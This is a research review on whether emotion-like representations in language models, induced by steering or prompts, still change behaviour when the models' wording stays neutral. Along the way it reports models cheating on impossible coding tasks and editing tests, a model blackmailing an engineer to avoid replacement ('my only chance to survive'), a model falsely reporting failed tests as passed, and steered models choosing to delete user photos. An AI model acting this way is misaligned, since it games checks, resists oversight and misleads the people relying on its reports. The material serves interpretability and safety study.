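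A small average effect can hide larger effects that cancel out, if an emotion helps with some questions and hurts with others. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues trained a small program called EmotionRL to choose an emotional sentence for each question. It did better than using the same emotion for every question, and they conclude that the variation is not just noise. But a model will sometimes give different answers to any six rewordings of a question, and a program might learn which rewording suits which question even if none of them were emotional. A version that chose among six neutral sentences would show how much of the gain depends on emotion.

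Zhao and colleagues did not try to make the model itself angry or afraid, so their results leave open whether a stronger state in the model would lower its accuracy. They did find that putting an emotional sentence before a standard test question has almost no effect. This makes the method a poor starting point for studying persistence, because an instruction to use flat wording would have almost no effect to remove.

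### Criterion and ability in judging hazards

Accuracy can also conceal a change in how cautious a model is. An inspector who rarely declares buildings unsafe might be bad at seeing damage, or might see it well but demand a great deal of evidence before closing a building. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe buildings that the inspector flags, F the share of other buildings flagged by mistake, and z the function that converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Then

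d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The quantity d′ measures how well the inspector tells unsafe buildings from safe ones, and c is the decision criterion. A high c means the inspector requires strong evidence before flagging a building.

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) applied this method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images and text. Zhou computed a fear direction by comparing photographs of frightening and neutral scenes, after removing pictures of disasters and damaged buildings so that the direction would not simply detect rubble. The model then judged 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe, from photographs taken after earthquakes.

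| Steering | Unsafe buildings flagged | Other buildings flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 of 37 | 10 of 28 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 of 37 | 0 of 28 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 of 37 | 2 of 28 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Because z is infinite for a proportion of 0, Zhou adds 0.5 to each count of buildings and 1 to each total. Without steering, H is then 10.5/38 and F is 0.5/29, which gives the first row.

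Adding a direction for fear nearly tripled the number of unsafe buildings that the model caught, but the model also flagged ten buildings that it should not have. It flagged buildings more readily (its criterion fell by 1.52), while its ability to tell unsafe buildings from safe ones declined slightly. Adding a direction for happiness at the same strength raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged by only 2.7 percentage points. Zhou could not find a usable strength for sadness, so it is unclear whether the shift is specific to fear or would follow from any unpleasant emotion.

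The estimates of ability are fragile. The random direction seems to have reduced d′ more than fear did, but the decline comes mostly from two mistakes among 28 buildings. Any disturbance of this size may reduce the model's ability somewhat. Size alone is a much weaker explanation for the large change in criterion, because the random direction produced less than a third of that change.

Zhou also found that fear affected the decision mainly through the model's description of the damage. The model first writes a structured description, then receives it with similar past cases and safety rules and chooses a rating. Steering only during the description produced 94% of the increase in buildings flagged as unsafe, while steering only during the decision, with the description taken from an unsteered run, produced 6%.

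Replacing the model's earlier text with text from a neutral run almost eliminated the shift, even though the steering was still active when the model decided. The effect therefore passed mainly through the earlier text, which was an inspection form. The form did not carry the effect simply by describing worse damage, since average severity rose both when Zhou added fear and when Zhou subtracted it. A judge might find no emotional wording in such a form, even though it influenced the decision. Flat wording can therefore rule out emotional words as the cause of a shift, but the model's own text could still be the cause.

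The distinction between criterion and ability also applies to the other outcomes. In the gambling curve that Tak and colleagues fitted, the bias b corresponds to the criterion and is lower in a cautious model. The sensitivity to expected value, τ, is closer to ability and is lower in a confused model.

The two models that Miao and colleagues tested already refused at least 98% of harmful requests from calm users, so distress could hardly raise that figure. We therefore can't tell from their data whether users' distress made the models more cautious in general or worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Testing requests of intermediate risk, which a model refuses about half the time, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

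### Which outcomes suit a suppression test

Suppose an instruction to use flat wording halved each effect and did not affect neutral runs. The table shows roughly how many independent trials per condition a researcher would need to detect this reduction with 80% power, using the same sample-size formula as before.

| Outcome and induction | Shift | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe buildings flagged, fear steering | 27.0% to 75.7% | about 110 |
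| Refusals by Qwen3-8B, distressed user | 6.3% to 21.1% | about 570 |
| Maths accuracy of GPT-OSS, angry user | 94.7% to 92.9% | about 22,000 |
| Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, distressed user | 17.2% to 19.5% | about 34,000 |

Using the same items in every condition would reduce these numbers, but not enough to make the last two practical. The long-run score in the card game is also unsuitable, because it shows no reliable effect to divide by. Qwen2.5-7B settles on one deck earlier, and this effect is large enough to test with about 75 runs per condition. However, it stands out among many combinations of model and agent, so it may shrink in a replication.

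Single gambles under steering are the most promising choice. The shift is graded, a researcher can set the stakes so that the model gambles only some of the time, and the curve distinguishes bias from confusion. The hazard task has a larger documented effect and better controls, but the evidence comes from one model and 65 buildings. Qwen3-8B's refusals change enough to measure, but a researcher would first have to show that inducing an emotion in the model, rather than in the user, has a similar effect.

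The two strongest candidates rely on steering, as do the large changes in Claude's cheating and blackmail. Ordinary events may have weaker effects, though not always. Gemma used the answer key more often after Jhaveri and colleagues rejected its answers, and the increase is large enough for a suppression test if it comes from frustration and not from the information the rejections gave about its answers.

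## Do the shifts survive when the emotional wording is gone?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full experiment, which would induce an emotion in a model, tell it to use flat wording in only some runs, and compare what it then does. Several studies have done part of this. Tak and colleagues induced emotions and measured gambles, but never told the model to hide anything. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* compares replies given under a "calm" instruction, an "emotional" instruction and no instruction, but measures only the emotion that a second model detects in them. So there is no measured persistence ratio for any model.

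Researchers have shifted models' choices in settings where the model wrote few or no emotional words, either because its text happened to stay calm or because it could answer only with a letter or the name of a button. These results help show whether an emotion representation can affect a choice without passing through emotional words, which is the direct effect *a* in the earlier equation. They don't show whether an instruction to avoid emotional words would weaken the representation.

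### Cheating in calm prose

Sofroniew and colleagues used seven tasks in which no program could pass all the tests without cheating. One was the task with the impossible time limit, on which the "desperate" vector raised cheating from 30% to 100%. Across all seven, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when they subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1, and in about 70% when they added it at the same strength. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, and the model cheated in about 65% of runs when they subtracted it and about 10% when they added it.

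In the calm-looking transcript, the model had to add up lists of numbers faster than Python's built-in function can. It found that most of the test lists were evenly spaced, so it wrote a program that checks ten entries for even spacing and then applies a formula. If a list broke the pattern outside those ten entries, the program would return a wrong total without warning. The reasoning reads like that of a programmer looking for an optimisation. When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the transcript contained capitalised outbursts but the model used much the same shortcut, so the cheating does not seem to depend on emotional words.

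But this experiment did not instruct the model to sound neutral. Such an instruction pushes a model to hold emotion back, and might activate emotion deflection vectors that play no part when the text just happens to be calm. Sofroniew and colleagues also judged the absence of emotion by reading transcripts, not with a leakage test. They observed that visible signs of emotion generally grew with steering strength, so the runs behind the 70% figure may read less calmly than the example, which used half the strength of those runs. Readers can also miss traces of emotion. In an unsteered run, the "desperate" vector was active while the model wrote that a time limit "seems unreasonably strict", which most people would take for a technical comment.

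The blackmail experiment gives less support to a hidden effect. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and the model's reasoning became frantic. In one run it decided that threatening Kyle was "my only chance to survive", and writing those words before the threat may have helped to cause it. In an unsteered run that ended in blackmail, the email to Kyle was careful and deniable, but in its private reasoning beforehand the model had counted the minutes until new restrictions took effect. A supervisor who saw only the email would have found flat wording and changed behaviour, but imitation driven by the earlier wording could explain both.

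Adding either the "sad" or the "happy" vector reduced the blackmail rate, so the "desperate" vector contributes something more specific than unpleasantness.

### When a task is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a similar effect in three open models. They had each model write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning an old piano, that were going either well or badly. They told the models not to use emotional words or say how the task was going. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories and called this direction "task badness". It became more active as the number of reported test failures rose, up to about ten, but increasing other numbers in the same sentence had no comparable effect.

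They then gave Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests and told it not to edit the tests. The model edited them anyway in 97% of runs. The table shows how often it cheated when they subtracted different directions, each at a strength of 0.25.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task with steady progress | 77% |
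| Task badness, task part only | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, mood part only | 33% |

The task-badness direction has a mood part, which 53 emotion directions can account for, and a task part, which is the remainder. Comparing them is relevant to the earlier worry that failures used as an induction also give the model information about its work. Both parts affected cheating, but the mood part affected it far more. Some of that may be a general effect of steering with any emotion, since subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious connection to failed tests, also lowered the cheating rate by 14 points, while a random direction left it unchanged.

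The model's wording also changed, though less than its behaviour. On a second task, adding the task-badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%, and the model wrote more about going in circles and having no other way out. It gave the same excuse for editing a test whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction, typically that the test contained a typo. Without steering, it could also cheat after entirely technical reasoning. Finding out whether the resigned language contributed to the cheating would require comparing steered runs with and without it.

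A low rate of cheating can also have a bad cause. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the strength of subtraction to 0.5, cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. A researcher who counted only cheating would have called this model calm and honest, even though it no longer kept track of which tests had failed. Researchers could make the same mistake in a persistence experiment that subtracts an emotion vector to see whether choices return to normal.

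The other two models responded less consistently. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had access to a forbidden function that returned the right answer, subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it had no clear effect. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, steering could raise cheating on one task from 42% to 56% or lower it to 20%. It made no difference on another task, where the instructions left it unclear whether the shortcut was allowed.

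Real failures also shift the activations much less than steering does. Over the ten turns before Qwen first edited a test, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations, roughly a tenth of the steering dose. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural changes along this direction probably account for only part of the cheating without steering.

### Choices that leave no room for emotional words

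In the preference test by Sofroniew and colleagues, the model could answer only A or B, so nobody had to judge whether its text was calm. Steering with "blissful" or "hostile" still moved an activity's rating by hundreds of Elo points.

But this test could hardly have detected a mood, because the researchers steered only on the words describing half of the activities. If a vector had made the model more cheerful about everything, both options in a pair would have become more attractive and the ratings would have stayed about the same. Ratings could change only if the vector affected the steered activities more than the others. The steering strength was also 0.5, ten times the strength that was enough to make the model cheat in every run of the list-summing task.

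Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, avoided this problem by steering on the whole prompt, so that both options received the same treatment. They first looked for a direction specific to pain, using 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The other five covered fear, other negative emotions, bad news, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The direction is

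v = (average over painful sentences) − (average over control sentences),

after removal of the main patterns of variation among the controls. They found such a direction in all 25 open models they examined. It is the one Ferrara later used in the experiment with the photographs and the desk lamp.

For the behavioural test, they told a model that it had two buttons, described what each did, and required it to reply with only a button's name. They analysed the first choice in each trial, before the model had written anything that could influence it. They used three Qwen 2.5 models, which they had trained to stop replying that an AI feels no pain. The table gives the share of the 32-billion-parameter model's first choices that went to the first option in each pair, under different kinds of steering.

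| Choice | None | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Agree with a false claim, or correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |
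| End the conversation, or continue | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

Deleting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, amounts to deleting the model. The shifts are very large, and they don't seem to come from general confusion. The steered model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering, and it still corrected false claims. Steering equally hard in a random direction rarely had the same effect. When Tagliabue and colleagues tried another 100 random directions on four of these comparisons, at most five matched the pain direction on any one comparison.

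It is less clear that the steered model behaved like a person in pain, who would usually try to make the pain stop. The model could choose between a button described as relieving its pain, with no penalty for pressing it, and one that did nothing. It pressed the relief button in 56% of trials when steered and 86% when not. The researchers also asked which button would be "better" to press and which "worse". On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button for both, so its choices don't show that it prefers harm. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it motivates escape. By the definition used here, the direction has a strong hidden effect on behaviour but only partly qualifies as affect-like.

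The order of the buttons also affects the choice. In a similar task, Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between a button that would relieve its pain but delete the user's photographs and one that did nothing. Under pain steering, the model chose deletion in 92% of trials when that button came first in the description and in 16% when it came second. Without steering, it never chose deletion in either order. Much of the effect in that comparison was therefore a bias towards whichever option came first. Steering strength matters too. Tagliabue and colleagues found that most choices stayed close to normal at half the usual strength, while at one and a half times the usual strength the pattern reversed with the position of the button.

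Ordinary conversation, the induction that most resembles real use, had no measurable effect. Tagliabue and colleagues used 140 conversations in which a user insults, dismisses or gaslights the model, all situations that activate the pain direction. Without steering, the model chose the button that deletes someone's family photographs in none of 560 first choices. A less extreme option might have shown a shift, but in this test there was none for a flat-wording instruction to remove.

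Berg and Kaiser's two-zone experiment also found that hidden steering can change choices. They took their vector from first-person passages about pleasant and unpleasant states and compared it with random directions of the same size. Cameron Berg worked on both this study and *The Pain Axis*, so the two are not fully independent. Ferrara's replication is a better check. It found nearly the same preference (80%) for deleting photographs over switching on a lamp in a version of the model without the extra training.

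### What a steered model reveals about its state

*Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, a news report in *Fortune* (Lake, 2026), places the pain study among research suggesting that emotion-like states can shape a model's behaviour in ways its text doesn't reveal. In the button task this is true by design, because the model could write only a button's name. In Ferrara's experiments the model could write more, and its text revealed a good deal.

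Ferrara steered models while they did neutral writing tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The steering was off during the first round of questions, which could have affected the answers, but leaving it on while the models were questioned made little difference. At about the strength used in the button task, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports, and Qwen2.5-32B always answered that nothing had changed.

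Ferrara also showed the steered answers to an unsteered copy of the same model and told it that someone else had written them. At a higher steering strength, the unsteered copy identified pain in 15% to 79% of the answers, depending on the model, and often labelled the rest of the Qwen models' answers as sadness. Steering towards pain makes a model write in a self-condemning way. When Llama 3.1 8B completed neutral sentences ending in "I feel:", 9 of 10 completions at the usual strength contained words such as "guilty" or "ashamed", although none mentioned hurting or aching. Reading such a model's work would reveal more about its state than asking it how it feels.

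A steered model can therefore fail to report a state while its wording still shows it. A researcher who took "nothing has changed" as proof that the model's text was neutral would miss most of the leakage. They would then overestimate persistence, because some of the remaining shift could still be passing through the self-condemning text.

The model still contained the information needed for a correct report. Ferrara trained a small add-on to report the steering, using transcripts with identical wording in every condition. It named the right state in all 40 new tasks, but was much worse at recognising states it had not been trained on. In the smaller Qwen model, it reported sadness as pain every time, so it may have learned to label particular directions without gaining a general ability to report the model's state.

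### Describing risks and taking them

The pain results come from models under strong steering in an unusual task. Research on risk taking, with no emotion involved, suggests more generally that a model's self-descriptions may not match its choices. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with directions related to risk. They then measured the models' answers to two personality questionnaires and their play in two games, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task and a card game in which the player decides how many cards to turn over. In both cases they read the probabilities of the possible answers, so the models wrote no text.

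The effect of a direction depended on what it was derived from. Directions from descriptions of adventurous people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed risk taking in 0 of 40. Directions from the model's own earlier choices changed risk taking in all 16 tests, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. The two kinds of direction were nearly at right angles to each other, so the researchers could combine them freely. When they added one and subtracted the other, the models' self-reports and behavior moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of combinations. For example, a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking greater risks.

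This makes it more plausible that flat wording and shifted choices could occur together, since wording and choice don't have to share a single internal cause. But it also raises a difficulty for the masking view. Emotion vectors usually come from stories about people who feel an emotion, which are closer to descriptions of adventurous people than to a model's own decisions. If emotion vectors worked like vectors built from those descriptions, they would change how a model talks but not what it chooses. The "desperate" vector does affect cheating and blackmail, so the result for risk may not carry over to emotion.

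A hidden effect on choices may also be narrower than a mood. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved directions derived from a model's own choices from one risk game to the other, the directions kept only 7% of their effect. An emotion that makes someone reckless in a card game should make them at least somewhat reckless in a balloon game too. Some directions derived from explicit instructions, such as to take maximum risks, changed both reports and behaviour, but they lost about two thirds of their effect on behaviour when the researchers removed simple cues, such as a tendency to pick larger numbers. An emotion vector could contain similar cues, which is a reason to measure several kinds of behaviour before calling a shift affect-like.

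*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports another difference between models' statements about feelings and their choices. The statements depend heavily on how the researcher asks. The study models each rating of anticipated feeling as proportional to the amount of money to the power ρ. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each outcome separately, ρ was between 0.16 and 0.20, so a win ten times as large increased the rating by only about half. When they rated many outcomes in one list, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.98, and the same increase in winnings multiplied the rating by seven to nine.

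Most models rated wins as more intense than equal losses, but their choices showed little sign of this difference. In those choices, a loss counted between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as an equal gain, depending on the model, compared with about 2.25 times in the classic estimate for people. The study didn't induce an emotion, so it can't show what a fear-like state would do, but it suggests that an instruction to use flat wording could change what a model says about feelings without changing what it chooses.

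### Emotional words in the reasoning

The main evidence on the other side comes from models that reason in writing before they decide. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models towards six emotions and had them play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other but both do best by cooperating. They placed the games in realistic settings and replaced emotional words in the options with neutral ones. To measure how far an emotion moved a decision, they used

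D = average of |y_e − y_0| / R,

where y_e is the choice under the emotion, y_0 the neutral choice and R the range of possible choices. A second measure counts a shift as positive if it goes the way psychological research predicts for people and as negative if it goes the opposite way.

Of 23 models, 18 became more sensitive to emotion steering when they wrote out their reasoning. In Qwen3 models with a built-in thinking mode, the shift grew and emotional words became more numerous as the thinking got longer. Lin and colleagues suggest that a small bias early in the reasoning builds up as the model continues. This is what would be expected if the model were imitating emotional words it had already written.

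However, the random directions in the same experiment point to a different explanation. The table averages the published results over the 23 models.

| | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Size of shift, emotion directions | 0.256 | 0.225 |
| Size of shift, random directions | 0.263 | 0.228 |
| Shift in the human direction, emotion directions | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Shift in the human direction, random directions | 0.003 | −0.002 |

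Random directions moved choices as far as emotion directions did, and reasoning increased the random directions' effect in 19 of the 23 models. Reasoning therefore seems to amplify almost any disturbance, emotional or not. The emotion directions differ from random ones in the small part of their shift that resembles human behaviour. That part was nearly as large when the models answered without writing any reasoning, and reasoning increased it in only nine models. If emotions changed choices mainly through emotional words, that part should have shrunk sharply when the models wrote no such words.

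The human-like part of the shift is only about 3% of the range of possible choices, so this modestly supports a direct effect. Much of it comes from the ultimatum game, in which a player accepts or rejects another's offer, and it was close to zero in the Gemma models in either condition.

The link between thinking length and emotional words also has other possible explanations. A longer text has room for more words of every kind, and a model may think longest about questions on which it is already undecided, where any push can change the answer. To reduce the shifts, Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the reasoning and asked the model to reconsider whenever the classifier flagged it. This made the shifts 4% to 9% smaller in five models. But the classifier used all the words, emotional or not, and asking the model to reconsider leaves the earlier words in the context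 window, so the result provides little evidence about what emotional words do.

Tak and colleagues say that emotional steering is largely cosmetic unless the model reasons first, which seems to conflict with the shifts that Lin and colleagues found without reasoning. Both can be right if only some decisions require reasoning. A model may have to reason about a gamble before an emotion can affect how it weighs the stakes, but it can choose immediately between deleting photographs and switching on a lamp. Even when a model has to reason, it may not need emotional words to do so. In Zhou's study of earthquake damage, fear steering affected the model's ratings almost entirely through a written inspection form.

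Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each and measured the "desperate" vector before the model began its reply. The vector was already more active on the versions that led to the most blackmail, both while the model read the emails and on the colon just before its reply. The frantic reasoning came afterwards, so it could be a sign of something that had already begun. But with only six versions, which also differed in other ways, the correlation can't show that the early activity caused the blackmail.

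Emotional words can be a sign of an emotion and also add to its effect, as when people sometimes talk themselves into a panic. Measuring that contribution would require replacing only the emotional words in a steered model's reasoning and letting the model choose again, which none of these studies did.

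## Does learning or being told to sound neutral change what is inside?

Steering holds an emotion vector in place whatever the model writes, but nothing does this when the emotion comes from three failed programs. An instruction to use flat wording might then leave the representation of that emotion unchanged, weaken it, or replace it with a different one. Most of the relevant experiments involve characters who hide a feeling or models trained to sound calmer, and only a few involve an instruction.

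### Vectors for hidden emotions

The stories used to derive ordinary emotion vectors make each character's emotion clear, so they reveal little about hidden emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and shows another. Each dialogue opens with a short scenario that states the real emotion and the reason for hiding it. In one, Cameron has again missed a promotion that was supposed to help with medical bills. Cameron is desperate but doesn't want to seem bitter, and tells a coworker only that the successful candidate "will do well in that role". The instructions for the dialogues ruled out any hint of the real emotion in the speaker's words.

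The researchers used 15 emotions and paired each hidden emotion with the other 14 as the one on display. That makes 15 × 14 = 210 pairs, and with 100 dialogues for each pair, 21,000 dialogues. They averaged Claude's activations over everything the speaker says and computed, for each hidden emotion e,

d_e = (average over dialogues that hide e) − (average over all emotions).

They then removed the main patterns of variation in neutral conversations, as they had with the ordinary vectors. They also made a second set of vectors for the displayed emotions.

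Every dialogue involves hiding something, so whatever all kinds of hiding have in common cancels out in the subtraction. But the speakers always have the emotion they are hiding, so the design can't separate having an emotion from hiding it. Sofroniew and colleagues had to look at what activates the vectors and what effects they have to find out what they represent.

Sofroniew and colleagues searched a large collection of documents for the passages that most activated each of what they call emotion deflection vectors. The vector for hidden anger responded to people saying "I am not angry" or "it's okay" when they had reason to be angry. The one for desperation responded to "No no no, it's just family stuff", a character's reply when someone asks if anything is wrong. The vectors for negative emotions also made words for the hidden emotion more likely, so they carry information about which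 emotion it is. The vectors for positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people have less reason to hide those emotions.

### The overlap with ordinary emotion vectors

For each emotion, the deflection vector and the ordinary vector point in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, was very low. The anger deflection vector was closer to the ordinary vectors for "docile" and "hurt", which is how people who hide their anger often come across.

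This raises the possibility that a deflection vector is only a blend of the emotions on display. To test it, Sofroniew and colleagues took the directions that capture 99% of the variation among the ordinary emotion vectors and removed them from each deflection vector. About 80% of its length remained. The removed part and the remainder are at right angles, so if the original length is 1, the length r of the removed part follows from

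1 = 0.8² + r², which gives r = 0.6.

Ordinary emotions therefore account for about 36% of a deflection vector's squared length. This is more overlap than chance would produce, since a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would keep nearly all its length after the ordinary emotions were removed. The remainder, which is most of the vector, still responded to people hiding an emotion and still favoured words for that emotion.

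### Calm replies to insults

Sofroniew and colleagues next looked for prompts that activate anger deflection in Claude's own replies. Nine of their prompts attacked the AI, for example by calling its work "worthless garbage", threatening to have it shut down or, much as in the invented trial, announcing that a superior model would replace it. Eight others described injustices, such as a neighbour who had been beating his children for years. The rest were calm, neutral or complimentary.

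Claude usually answered the attacks very calmly, and during these replies the anger deflection vector was active while the ordinary anger vector was not. When Claude responded to the injustices, it expressed its negative reaction openly, and the deflection vector was inactive. The deflection vector was also inactive for the calm and neutral prompts once the researchers had removed its overlap with ordinary emotions.

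This is close to what a persistence experiment would measure, but nobody had told Claude to use flat wording, and there was no condition in which it answered the same insults angrily. The ordinary anger vector may have been inactive because calm wording had displaced it, or because the insults never produced anything like anger.

Some of the vectors' activity is also hard to explain as hiding emotion. The anger deflection vector was active on some very positive prompts, and the researchers could not explain why. On tasks from Claude's training, the desperation deflection vector was active when the model worked through problems with many constraints. In one, where there was no obvious emotion to hide, the model was adding up letter values to find a word with the right total, and noted that "block" came to 43 (too low) and "bloom" to 57 (too high).

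*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It argues that Anthropic's method can't distinguish an emotion from features of a situation that tend to accompany it, such as how severe the constraints are or how likely someone is to be watching. The criticism concerns ordinary emotion vectors, but it applies at least as well to deflection vectors. People who hide their anger usually have an audience and something to lose, so a vector made from such scenes could partly represent the audience and the stakes.

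### Why deflection is not hidden anger

If the anger deflection vector represented a speaker's unexpressed anger, adding it to the activations should have some of the effects of anger. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The researchers first had the model continue short scenes. In one, David is grieving for his grandmother and a friend asks if she can help. Without steering, David said he felt lost. When the researchers added the sadness deflection vector, he said "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." When they subtracted the ordinary "sad" vector, he said he was glad to see her and really excited. Both interventions removed the open sadness, but David seemed to have no grief left after the subtraction, whereas with the deflection vector he avoided talking about it. When the researchers added the fear deflection vector to another scene, a man whose creditor had threatened to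 kill him denied being afraid of anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues also returned to the blackmail scenario. In one transcript, the anger deflection vector became active as Alex, the AI character, wrote its measured email to Kyle, while the ordinary anger vector showed little activity. Steering with deflection vectors had modest or insignificant effects on the blackmail rate, whereas steering with the ordinary "desperate" vector had raised it by 50 percentage points. The researchers argue that if the anger deflection vector represented hidden anger, strong enough steering with it should have increased blackmail. They conclude that deflection vectors represent that an emotion is not being shown, rather than a hidden emotion.

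For anger, the blackmail test is weaker than it looks, because even the ordinary anger vector didn't steadily increase blackmail. The blackmail rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then fell, as Alex became too angry to use the affair as leverage. A small effect on blackmail is therefore compatible with hidden anger. Desperation would be a better test, since its ordinary vector has a large and consistent effect on blackmail. The scenes with David are more convincing because the two kinds of vector led to visibly different behaviour.

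These findings remove the most obvious candidate for a masked state. The masking view requires a representation that stays active behind flat wording and also influences choices. Deflection vectors are active behind calm wording but seem to have little influence. Ordinary emotion vectors do influence choices, but the one for anger was inactive while Claude calmly answered insults. Suppose the same happened in the invented trial when the researcher told the model to use flat wording. The "desperate" vector would weaken, a deflection vector would become active, and the model would take the coin toss about as often as in the calm version. The deflection vector would still represent an unexpressed emotion, but it would not make the model cautious.

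However, both kinds of vector can be active in the same run. Sofroniew and colleagues note that the ordinary "desperate" vector revealed the urgency behind Alex's professional-looking email. A defender of the masking view could say that desperation was the hidden state there, and that deflection was only a sign of hiding, like the sweating of Gross's students. Adding that sign to a model would not give it an emotion to hide, just as making people sweat would not make them disgusted. This would explain why steering with deflection vectors has a weak effect. It is harder to explain why the anger vector was inactive in the calm replies, unless the insults caused no anger.

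All of this evidence comes from one model and one research group. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the group released neither its code nor its texts, so the replication had to reconstruct them. It examined how emotion vectors are arranged in a version of Google's Gemma without assistant training, but did not repeat the causal tests. It is therefore unknown whether deflection vectors have equally little effect in other models.

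### Telling a model to stay calm

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* comes closer to testing an instruction to use flat wording. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, replied to emotional messages in the style of Reddit comments. They were given either no added instruction, "You are very emotional", or "You always remain calm and composed". A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then judged which emotion each reply expressed. The table shows how often that emotion matched the one in the user's message. For example, the first figure means that Qwen3-4B answered 17.8% of angry messages angrily.

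| Model and instruction | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 17.8% | 40.2% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen, emotional | 9.0% | 48.0% | 94.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen, calm | 5.7% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 83.8% |
| Llama, none | 15.5% | 37.2% | 49.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama, emotional | 19.8% | 49.7% | 82.1% | 33.1% |
| Llama, calm | 14.0% | 42.5% | 50.7% | 83.1% |

The emotional instruction mainly made the models sound sad or sorry. It raised the share of sad messages that received a sad reply, but it also made the models answer many other messages sadly. Only about 15% of their sad replies were to sad users. The calm instruction had a much smaller effect overall, although it cut Qwen's angry replies to angry users by two thirds. In Llama, it slightly increased fearful replies to fearful users. Because an instruction to be calm can affect one emotion and not another, a persistence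 experiment would have to check that it works for the emotion being studied.

The study's abstract describes the models' internal states as "malleable" because simple instructions can influence them. But this part of the study measured only the text of the replies. A model that wrote more calmly while its internal state stayed the same would have produced the same results as one whose state had become calmer.

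In separate experiments, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the emotion of a message from a model's activations. The probes chose among seven categories and were right 79% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 77% for Llama 3.2 3B. Another probe, used while the model was writing its reply, could still detect the user's original emotion from the activations hundreds of tokens later. Anger and fear remained detectable longest. The description of this experiment mentions no instruction to be calm or emotional.

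Together, the two results do not show that the models stay angry while sounding neutral, because the probe detects the *user's* emotion, which the model need not share. The probe may also detect that emotion from the subject of the reply, since angry messages tend to be about different things from joyful ones.

The researchers did not apply the probes while the calm instruction was in force, though they had everything they needed to do so easily: the models, the messages, the instructions and the probes. Even then, the result would apply only to a particular kind of instruction. "You always remain calm and composed" describes the model's character as well as its wording, which makes it closer to Gross's reappraisal instruction than to his suppression instruction.

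### Training Gemma to respond calmly

Soligo and colleagues tried both prompting and training to reduce the distress that Gemma 3 27B expresses. To measure distress, they gave models tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly rejected the answers. A judge model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70% of Gemma's conversations contained strong negative emotion (a score of at least 5), compared with less than 1% for models other than Google's Gemma and Gemini. In the worst cases, Gemma's replies stopped making sense and contained long strings of sad faces.

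Reassuring prompts lowered the average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. So a researcher can't assume that an instruction will make a model this prone to distress use neutral wording.

The researchers then collected some of the calm replies, removed the reassuring text from the prompts, and used the replies for training. Simply training Gemma to copy 650 calm replies didn't reduce its distress. What worked was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. Let P be the probability that the model in training gives to a reply and P₀ the probability that the original model gives to it. For each pair, training reduces the loss

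L = −log σ(β[log(P(calm)/P₀(calm)) − log(P(distressed)/P₀(distressed))]),

where σ is the same function as in the gambling curve and β is a constant. The loss falls when the calm reply becomes more likely relative to the distressed one. It depends only on the probabilities of the two texts, so nothing in it directly rewards a change in the model's internal state.

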